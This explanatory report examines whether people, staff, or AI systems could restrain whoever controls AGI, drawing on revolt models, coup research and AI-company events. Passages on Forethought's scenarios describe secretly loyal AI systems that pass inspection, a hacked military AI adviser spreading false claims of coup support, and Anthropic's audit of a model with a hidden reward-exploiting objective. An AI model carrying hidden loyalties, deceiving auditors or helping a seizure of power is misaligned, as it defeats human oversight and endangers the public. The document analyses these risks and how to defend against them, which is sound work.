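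Members of a winning bloc would have another reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent such a split, and a single country's government could hold it together.

A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that already had 90% of world output could take most of the rest, and others could not undo this later by copying its technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

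A single company could outgrow the rest of the world only if it did so before its lead ended. Forethought imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of factories and machines, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To overtake it, the company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion when its monopoly ended. Forethought later added that much faster doubling is more plausible if the company starts building after a software intelligence explosion. Even then, the government would have to let the company build an industrial base large enough to threaten the state.

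## Could popular unrest restrain whoever controls AGI?

Rulers have usually had to worry about their own people because they needed them to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army, and the people could stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose their influence over society without a sudden AI takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people might refuse orders.

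A government or company that controlled AGI might need far fewer people. Whether unrest could still restrain it would depend on what people stood to gain from a revolt and how likely they were to win.

### When revolt pays

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) argues that a rich elite may accept democracy because the poor threaten revolution. The threat is greatest when the poor have little to lose, for example in a recession. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. The elite receives a share *t* of all income, and the citizens receive the remaining 1 − *t*. A revolt always succeeds but permanently destroys a share *m* of the economy. The citizens then divide the remaining 1 − *m*, so they gain from revolt whenever *t* is greater than *m*.

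Revolts do not always succeed, and AGI might make success much less likely. We can extend the model by adding a chance of success, *p*, which Acemoglu's version does not include. If a failed revolt leaves the citizens with nothing, revolt pays when

*p*(1 − *m*) > 1 − *t*.

Suppose the elite takes half of all income, and a revolt would destroy 30% of the economy and have an 80% chance of success. To the citizens, revolting is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the original economy, which is more than the 0.5 they have now, so the elite has to take the threat of revolt seriously.

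Now suppose that AGI raises the elite's share to 90% and lowers the chance of success to 5%. The citizens have a much greater grievance, but revolting is worth only 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 to them, less than the 0.1 they already have. They would need a chance of success above 14% for revolt to be worthwhile.

The table shows the chance of success above which revolt is worthwhile. In the first example, people would have needed a chance above 71%. Inequality makes people willing to accept worse odds, so AGI would remove the threat of revolt only if it lowered the chance of success by more than growing inequality lowered this threshold.

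| Elite's share of income | If revolt destroys 30% of the economy | If revolt destroys 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | Never pays |
| 70% | 43% | Never pays |
| 90% | 14% | 50% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 5% |

The last column may be closer to an economy that runs on AI. Rebels who captured the data centres might find that the owners had deleted the models, or that nobody on the rebels' side knew how to run them.

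The model also depends only on shares of income. If the economy grew tenfold while the citizens' share fell from 50% to 10%, they would be twice as rich. They would have more reason to revolt under the formula, but people who live comfortably may not want to risk everything on a small chance of getting more. Acemoglu's version assumes that the citizens share the gains equally and leaves out the temptation to let others take the risks.

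An elite can try to prevent a revolt by sharing its income. In Acemoglu's model, however, citizens can organise only at certain times, and the elite has no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. Let *q* be the chance that the citizens can organise in any future year, and let *β* be how much they value next year's income relative to this year's. A payment that the elite makes only in years when it feels threatened is worth

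1 − *β*(1 − *q*)

of what the same payment would be worth if it were permanent. If *β* is 0.95, this comes to about 53% when *q* is 0.5, but only about 10% when *q* is 0.05.

Acemoglu uses this to explain why elites give people the vote. Voting rights can last after riots end, so citizens who get the vote have less need to revolt while they can. If people expected AGI to take away their ability to organise, *q* would be close to zero, and a promise of generous welfare payments would mean little to them. They would have good reason to demand lasting rights, or to revolt, before they lost that ability.

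### How often mass movements have won

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected the best-known data on how often such movements succeed. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they found 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and tried to overthrow a regime rather than reform it. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

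Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) extended the data to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded outright. Nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when 65% succeeded. From 2010 to 2019, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones succeeded.

These rates give a rough estimate of *p*. If a revolt would destroy 30% of the economy and has a 51% chance of success, it becomes worthwhile once the elite takes more than 64% of income. With a 34% chance, the elite's share has to exceed 76%. The true odds for a typical population are probably worse, because people are more likely to start a campaign when they think they can win. But a nonviolent campaign may destroy much less than 30% of the economy.

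In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline mainly to the movements themselves. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s, but average peak participation has been 1.3% since 2010. Movements had also come to rely on demonstrations and neglected general strikes and mass civil disobedience. By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more emphasis on governments' success at keeping their supporters loyal, especially the security forces.

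The first explanation is particularly worrying in the case of AGI. Chenoweth finds that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. But AGI would weaken strikes, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have hardly any money. People could still march, but marches already seem to work less well than they used to.

### What machine-breaking achieved in England

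Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of English farm labourers' winter income before machines took over the work. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began the Captain Swing riots, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year.

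Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines helped cause the riots. They located machines using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with at least one.

This comparison could be misleading, for instance if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also used differences in soil, which did not depend on the risk of riots. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and parishes with more heavy clay soil had fewer machines and fewer riots. The soil comparison implies more than six extra riots for each recorded machine, while the direct comparison implies about 0.4. Because these estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more certain than its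 size.

Labourers rioted less near manufacturing towns, where they could look for other work. Threshing machines increased rioting more where landowners had enclosed common land and so taken away another source of support. AGI could leave people with fewer alternatives than the threshing machine did, because it could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But the riots may have helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote and gave seats in Parliament to the growing industrial cities.

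Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared the election of 1830, held before most of the riots, with the election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. Candidates who supported reform gained more seats where there had been more riots nearby. The riots explain about half of the reformers' gain in the simplest estimate, and all of it in others. The riots do not predict the result in 1830, so it is less likely that the affected areas had already favoured reform.

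The labourers did not get the vote. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mainly by adding people with enough property. The labourers' unrest helped disperse power, but only among people better off than they were.

Researchers disagree about how much fear of revolution mattered. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) looked at how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role. Violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside did not. The rural result seems to conflict with their earlier finding, although rural riots could have influenced voters without influencing sitting members.

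Investors do not seem to have expected a revolution. Cox and Saiegh (2022), in *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, attribute movements in British government bond prices to speculation about revolutions abroad and unstable governments at home, rather than to serious doubts about the regime's survival. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, interpret the Great Reform Act of 1832 as part of an effort to constrain the executive, and argue that these constraints made it possible to expand the state's power to repress. Parliament spent heavily on policing almost immediately afterwards. A modern legislature might similarly gain more control over the government's AI systems and then allow the government to buy many more of them.

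England may still be typical in having reformed under threat of revolution. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led to pre-emptive reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But the English labourers had advantages that people might lack after AGI. Farmers still needed them for other work, and reformers in Parliament were already looking for a majority.

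### Governments that do not need their people

Oil-funded governments are a closer comparison because they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these governments can also use oil money to keep the army and other important groups loyal. They expect governments funded by AI profits to become similarly independent of their citizens.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison to companies in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies could both neglect people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens' education and health.

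There is some evidence that oil helps dictators survive protests. In *Mass protests and the resource curse*, Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018) used a version of Chenoweth's campaign data to study protests between 1945 and 2006. They found that repression was more likely to end protests in oil-rich dictatorships and more likely to provoke a backlash in oil-poor ones. They think this is because oil-rich governments can better withstand criticism at home and abroad.

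In Chenoweth's data, governments almost always gave way when 3.5% of the population joined a campaign at its peak, which would be nearly 12 million people in the United States. Bahrain and Brunei are exceptions, and both have relied heavily on oil or gas. Two cases are too few to establish that oil or gas was the reason, and Bahrain's government also had help from Saudi troops.

Popular unrest can also bring down governments that live on oil revenue. In 2019, mass protests brought down Algeria's president and an Iraqi government, both in countries that depend on oil and gas. In Iran, strikes by oil workers cut off much of the shah's revenue before the revolution of 1979. An oil state still needs people to run its oil industry. A state whose industry ran itself would be harder to stop, but it would probably need electricians, chip engineers and construction workers for a long time before it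 got there.

Norway shows that a government with a large oil income can still serve its people. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. To follow its example, a country would need strong institutions before AGI arrived.

### How AI could weaken resistance

Oil money can pay for more police, but AI could also make each officer more effective. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it could put pressure on anyone.

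*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest in China with government purchases of facial recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products. Protest can therefore backfire by leading a government to buy better tools against the next protest. These systems fall far short of AGI, so the chance of a successful revolt could decline long before AI replaces most workers.

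AI could also persuade people not to resist. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading a whole population to accept a loss of political power. A developer would also have to compete with other people's AI systems, unless it controlled most of what people read and heard.

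People may fail to unite even if nobody manipulates them. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give the example of digital artists. In 2022 many of them thought the threat from AI was exaggerated and decided to wait. Within a year, image generators had improved so much that many artists lost income.

Park and Tegmark model a conflict between a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people and opponents who want to use AI without such limits. Suppose that the opponents are united and *s* times as strong as the whole movement, which is split into *k* equal groups. The groups fight one at a time, so the odds of winning any single battle are 1 to *sk*. A defeat moves the fight on to the next group, and a victory moves it back towards the opponents. The movement's overall chance of winning is

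(1 − (*sk*)^*k*) / (1 − (*sk*)^(*k* + 1)).

In the model, a united movement has a 33% chance of winning against opponents twice as strong. The chance falls to 24% if the movement splits into two groups, 17% with three and about 12% with four. A movement may do better with some division if its opponents are weak and divided, but unity becomes the best strategy once the opponents are strong enough.

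People still have to decide whether unity is worth the trouble. In the model, joining a wider coalition has an immediate cost, while the benefits of winning come later. A group should join when

(increase in the chance of winning) × (present value of winning) > (cost of joining).

Suppose a group loses 1 by joining and gains 1 every year if it wins, and uniting three groups raises their chance of winning from 17% to 33%. With a discount rate of 10%, winning is worth about 9.5 and joining brings an expected benefit of about 1.6, so the group joins. With a rate of 30%, winning is worth only about 2.9 and joining brings about 0.5, so the group stays out. People will also stay out if they think the movement is bound to lose or don't expect AI to threaten their own jobs.

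Park and Tegmark support the model with historical examples, but these cannot show how often threatened groups fail to unite. Rapid automation could also help the movement. Lawyers, accountants, programmers and drivers would more easily see their common interest if AI threatened them all in the same year than if it threatened one group each decade.

### Could people act in time?

People could act before AGI makes them powerless. While developers still need workers, customers and permits, a general strike or a hostile election could slow them down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Large-scale unrest could interrupt that progress.

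But people may not feel much need to act while they still can. If wages rose for a time before collapsing, as in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, people would have the most bargaining power while they were doing well. They would have to act on losses they expected rather than losses they had already suffered. This is possible, since some people have begun to protest against AI while most people still have jobs.

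Political change may also be too slow. The Reform Act became law 22 months after the first Swing riots, and it still didn't give the labourers the vote. If automated research made AI progress three times as fast, 22 months would bring as much progress as five and a half years at today's pace. Unrest would be more useful if it could quickly bring about a temporary halt, because that would leave time to work out a lasting reform.

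Another reply is that people keep their votes when they lose their jobs. Retired people cannot strike, yet democratic governments spend a great deal on them. If elections remained free and the winners really governed, unemployed people could vote to tax AI companies, break them up or take them into public ownership.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would be enough. Politicians might depend on AI systems to advise them and write their laws, so voters could choose the politicians but have little influence over policy. A government that did not need its citizens would also lose less by taking away their rights. The comparison with retired people is imperfect, because retirees live among workers, taxpayers and soldiers who care about them and expect to retire themselves.

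History gives some support to both sides. Harvard Magazine cites V-Dem Institute research on 96 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which countries became less democratic. Nearly 70% of the countries ended up under authoritarian rule. Yet most countries where democracy broke down later recovered it, especially over the last 30 years. Those recoveries happened while governments still needed human workers and soldiers, so they may not be a good guide to what would happen after AGI.

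Extreme inequality would add to the danger. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy is less likely to last in very unequal societies, because the rich have more to gain from a coup that would end redistribution. Voters can also choose only their own government, so if an American company built AGI first, people in Nigeria or Germany would have no vote on how the United States regulated it.

Redistribution could help people keep their influence, but its form matters. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on government payments have less power over the government, and it has more power over them. Owning shares in AI companies might put people in a stronger position, since a government can usually cut a welfare payment more easily than it can confiscate property. They would still need courts willing and able to protect those shares.

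Protesters could use AI too. Chenoweth's laboratory at Harvard has been studying whether AI tools could help movements plan strategy and find weak points among a regime's supporters. Even small movements can win if they persuade the right people to withdraw their support, because others may then follow. Open-weight models would be especially useful for this, since the developer could not cut off a movement's access to them.

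Protesters would be less well equipped than the government, though. Open models are months behind the best closed ones, and a government has cameras, police records and far more computing power. Better tools for organising can also make protests less impressive. Chenoweth thinks that demonstrations convey less urgency now that the internet has made it easy to gather a crowd. Officials could ignore a million letters even more easily if AI might have written them. AI would probably help protesters more if they used it to find and win over the people whose cooperation the developer still needed.

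## Would a seizure of power still need many people to cooperate?

Mass protest often succeeds by persuading insiders to stop cooperating. Soldiers can disobey an order, officials can delay or leak it, and engineers can resign rather than carry it out. Such resistance can work without a mass movement, because a few people in the right jobs may be able to stop a plot.

The risk that a participant will expose a plot to seize power depends on how many people the plot needs. Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, compared with 60% for one that needs ten and 86% for one that needs three. If AI systems could do the work of 97 of the 100, the plotters would face a much lower risk that someone involved would expose them.

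### Why people go along with a coup

People stop deciding independently once a coup is in the open. For his book *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, using hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he sees a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed chose the side they expected to win, and said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

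In a simple version of such a game, an officer loses *a* by joining a coup that fails and *b* by opposing one that succeeds. If *p* is the officer's estimate of the coup's chance of success, joining is the safer choice when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If joining a failed coup is twice as bad for the officer as opposing a successful one, the officer joins once success seems more than two-thirds likely. The formula leaves out the officer's opinion of the coup. Plotters therefore try to make success seem more likely, usually by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won.

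A coup can fail by the same logic. In Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on parliament.

Orbach accepts Singh's general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were beginning to think the revolt would succeed. It failed after the emperor ordered the army to put it down, because few officers would defy a ruler they regarded as divine. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, as Singh's theory implies they should. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone,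 and crowds surrounded the tanks. When many people share a belief about who has the right to rule, they can judge which side others are likely to take.

Rulers worry that their own guards will turn on them, since armed forces strong enough to protect a state can also threaten it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a strong foreign enemy makes the army more loyal, because officers who overthrew the government would have to defeat that enemy themselves. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) points out that soldiers can also stand aside while an uprising removes the ruler. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it has little reason to save the ruler unless the rebels threaten the whole elite.

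An AI race could therefore make officers less likely to refuse to take part, by giving them a foreign enemy to fear. A ruler with AI guards would still depend on whoever had trained them, and on the systems not turning against him, even though such guards could be strong without having careers to protect under the next regime.

### How AI could remove the human veto

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They describe three developments that would make a coup easier.

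An AI workforce that obeys a single leader could come about without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines a company that trains its automated engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want the systems to have ethical limits too, but managers say this would hurt productivity. The systems would then obey instructions that are legal but dangerous, such as an order to build a secret loyalty into their successors.

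A head of state might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and fear of a foreign rival might rush them into service before anyone had settled whether the law or his orders came first. The robots might then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. The last people able to stop this might be the officials who approved buying the robots, before anyone had done anything illegal.

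Secret loyalties could get past those officials as well. In Forethought's main scenario, a chief executive first replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. The company's systems eventually design weapons for the army. The army's inspectors could veto the weapons, but they find nothing wrong in testing and so don't know that they need to.

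Training a model to deceive its users would be very hard today. Forethought notes that it takes a lot of technical work, and that researchers have so far produced only basic deception that is easy to find. Automated research could remove the need for human accomplices. Detection might improve too, but auditors could have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, which would matter even if the army still consisted of people. A chief executive might demand unrestricted use of hacking and weapons-design systems that the company kept from most of its staff. He could then plan a takeover without consulting experts who might report him, and his opponents would have no equally capable systems to help them.

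Exclusive access could also help plotters win Singh's coordination game. In another Forethought scenario, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support.

| Development | Whose refusal it could remove | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Soldiers, officials and engineers who would disobey | The institution replaces them with AI |
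| Secret loyalties | Inspectors and commanders who would reject a disloyal system | The systems pass inspection and enter service |
| Exclusive access | Experts who would refuse to help, and rivals who could respond | A few people control much stronger AI than anyone else |

These scenarios describe how a coup could work but don't estimate how likely one is. Several also require people to give up their ability to block a coup beforehand, by automating an army or by letting one person use the best systems without supervision. The exception is a rapid, secret military build-up, in which a company or official uses AI and robots to make new weapons, because this would not require the army to have automated anything.

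### What plotters would still need

A new dictator would depend on other people for both chips and electricity, but withholding electricity could take effect much sooner. If foreign suppliers stopped selling him chips, the ones already in his data centres would keep working, perhaps for years. Refusing to supply chips would therefore be more useful against a slow seizure of power than against an overnight coup. Grid operators could cut off a data centre's electricity within minutes if they realised what was happening and it had no generators of its own.

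Getting enough armed force would be a more immediate problem for a company. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots that can do everything a soldier does would require significant technical progress, and a company would have to build or capture them in large numbers. It might not need enough to defeat the whole army, though. In some past coups, a few battalions were enough because they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

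Legitimacy is harder to manufacture. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns that a dictator or "rogue corporate actor" could use powerful AI to dominate the world. He acknowledges that it is awkward for him to name AI companies as a possible source of this danger. They have the data centres, models and expertise, and some have daily contact with enormous numbers of users. He thinks they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

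An elected leader would already have both. He could keep the courts and the legislature in place while AI systems replaced the officials who might have resisted him, and many people would still obey because his orders looked lawful. Lack of legitimacy therefore restrains a company more than a government. A company could get around this by working through a government, as in the classified council scenario from the 80,000 Hours profile.

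### What staff at AI companies have done

The largest staff revolt so far at an AI company strengthened its chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

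The revolt showed that the board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without the staff. It also showed that staff will not always use their power to restrain a leader. Many were loyal to Altman, and many had a financial interest in the company, which was planning a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. Coordination may also have mattered, since threatening to leave became less risky as more people signed.

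Staff at different companies have also tried to coordinate. In early 2026, the US Department of War was pressing AI companies to accept military terms that Anthropic had rejected, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in response. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", which is Singh's argument applied to resistance.

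Google signed a Pentagon deal after Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Turner announced his resignation in July 2026, saying that the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google told NDTV, in *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that these commitments are not binding.

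That same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might accelerate AI progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace that progress.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so this was not a revolt against management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave Gold supportive statements for *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories did not threaten to stop work or ask for an immediate pause.

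They did not all agree with one another either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that a Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter mainly because it created "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If staff later wanted to refuse to work on a dangerous project, they would know that many colleagues at rival companies shared their concern.

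Other employees have acted alone by resigning. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and said the world was in peril. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but when Coxon resigned, important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

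Resignations can alert the public, but they also remove the people most likely to object. Legal agreements can also silence those who leave. The Hill reported on a letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Six of them signed anonymously.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours is more optimistic. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that pressure from staff, journalists and advocates has achieved a lot with modest effort. Many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that talented people will leave or refuse to join if they see the company as the villain. The companies will fear this only as long as they need those people.

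### How long could staff keep this leverage?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the research would continue without human involvement.

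The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a November 2026 report by METR, which investigated the company from outside for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff were still in charge and used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

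Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence for these findings, to protect confidential information. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. It also warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate the improvement.

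In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such estimates are probably too high, but they help show how AI could weaken a walkout. If AI made each of a company's 1,000 researchers 12 times as productive and 950 of them left, the remaining 50 could still do as much as 600 researchers without AI. That might be enough for a leader with no close rivals.

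But if a rival also had 1,000 researchers with equally good AI, the company would work at a twentieth of the rival's speed. Each person who left would also take away 12 times as much output as before. AI assistance could therefore give staff more leverage while the AI still needed them and competitors were close behind. Their leverage would fall sharply once the AI could do the work alone. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance the field.

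Employees might keep the power to expose wrongdoing longer than the power to strike, because exposing it could take only one person with access to the right information. But a company that no longer needed its researchers could restrict that access to a few executives. Like the citizens in Acemoglu's model, staff would do better to secure lasting rights while they still have leverage. These could include protection for whistleblowers or a guarantee that several people can inspect every training run.

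### Could AI systems refuse instead?

If AI replaces the people who might have refused to help, developers could train it to refuse in their place. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should think and behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

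OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is less direct about the company itself. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI promises not to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. The Spec also ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from business customers and users, so it protects more clearly against a customer who wants to misuse a model than against an OpenAI executive who wants to change the rules.

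Forethought recommends more specific rules. AI systems should follow the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around the company's security. No one person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules are hard to apply because a plot can look like ordinary work. It might involve lobbying, which is legal, or searching for weaknesses in military software, which is also the first step in repairing them. In a constitutional crisis, an AI system might have to judge which of two authorities was acting lawfully.

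Copies of one AI model will also probably respond to an order in much the same way, whereas soldiers may disagree about it. That could be an advantage if the model refused reliably. If it did not, a trick that worked on one copy might work on all of them, which is one reason Forethought wants armies to use AI from several independent developers.

An officer who is asked to join a coup may report the request as well as refuse it. A model that only refuses, and keeps no record of the conversation, doesn't create the risk of being reported, so a plotter can keep trying. If the model refused a disguised request 99% of the time, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Forethought therefore recommends that companies keep records of how people use their systems and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

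Companies can test whether a model would refuse to help with a coup by having independent groups try to get its help. Secret loyalties require a different test, because a disloyal model could behave perfectly until the person it served gave an order. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. A real secret loyalty could be much harder to find, especially if a more capable AI had designed it to escape detection in an audit.

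The most serious objection is that whoever trains the model can change it. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models and does not fully apply to its specialised ones. Forethought notes that employees at AI companies can use "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards. An executive who planned to seize power would not need to get past the safeguards in the public version of Claude.

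A model could in principle resist attempts to remove its safeguards, but then its developers might also be unable to correct its mistakes. Anthropic's constitution takes the more cautious option of keeping Claude correctable. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to avoid retraining. Its refusal therefore restrains Anthropic's leaders only as long as they need other people's help to retrain it or replace it with a model that would comply.

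Companies could make that help necessary. They could require several people to approve any change to a model's rules, keep records that executives cannot alter, and have outside auditors inspect each new model. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many such safeguards, but it thinks many would-be usurpers would try to seize power only if an easy chance arose. Removing the safeguards would also alert colleagues and officials who stood to lose power, provided the company still had enough people to object.

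## What have the public and governments done to restrain AI developers so far?

The public and governments made their first serious attempts to restrain AI companies in 2025 and 2026. Residents campaigned against data centres, voters backed politicians who promised to regulate AI, and governments used contracts, investigations and new laws. They had leverage because developers still needed land, electricity, customers and legal permission, though AGI might later weaken that leverage.

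Strikes over AI have had some success, although mostly against employers that use it rather than companies that develop it. American video-game performers began a strike in July 2024 that lasted more than ten months. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule that employers must get performers' consent before making AI replicas of their voices or likenesses. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so that employers can't use the replicas to make new material. The deal protected the performers' ability to strike again, but AI developers lost little from it.

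### How much has local opposition slowed data centres?

Local or state officials can often block a data centre by refusing it a site or a grid connection. According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills. People also oppose them out of fear that AI will take jobs and reduce human agency.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period (Fortune, 2026). *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) gives a lower figure for the second quarter but notes that investment was still rising.

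These sums are large even for the industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count made after their first-quarter results. But a blocked project's value usually covers several years of spending, a delay may last only a few months, and a company that one town turns away can try another.

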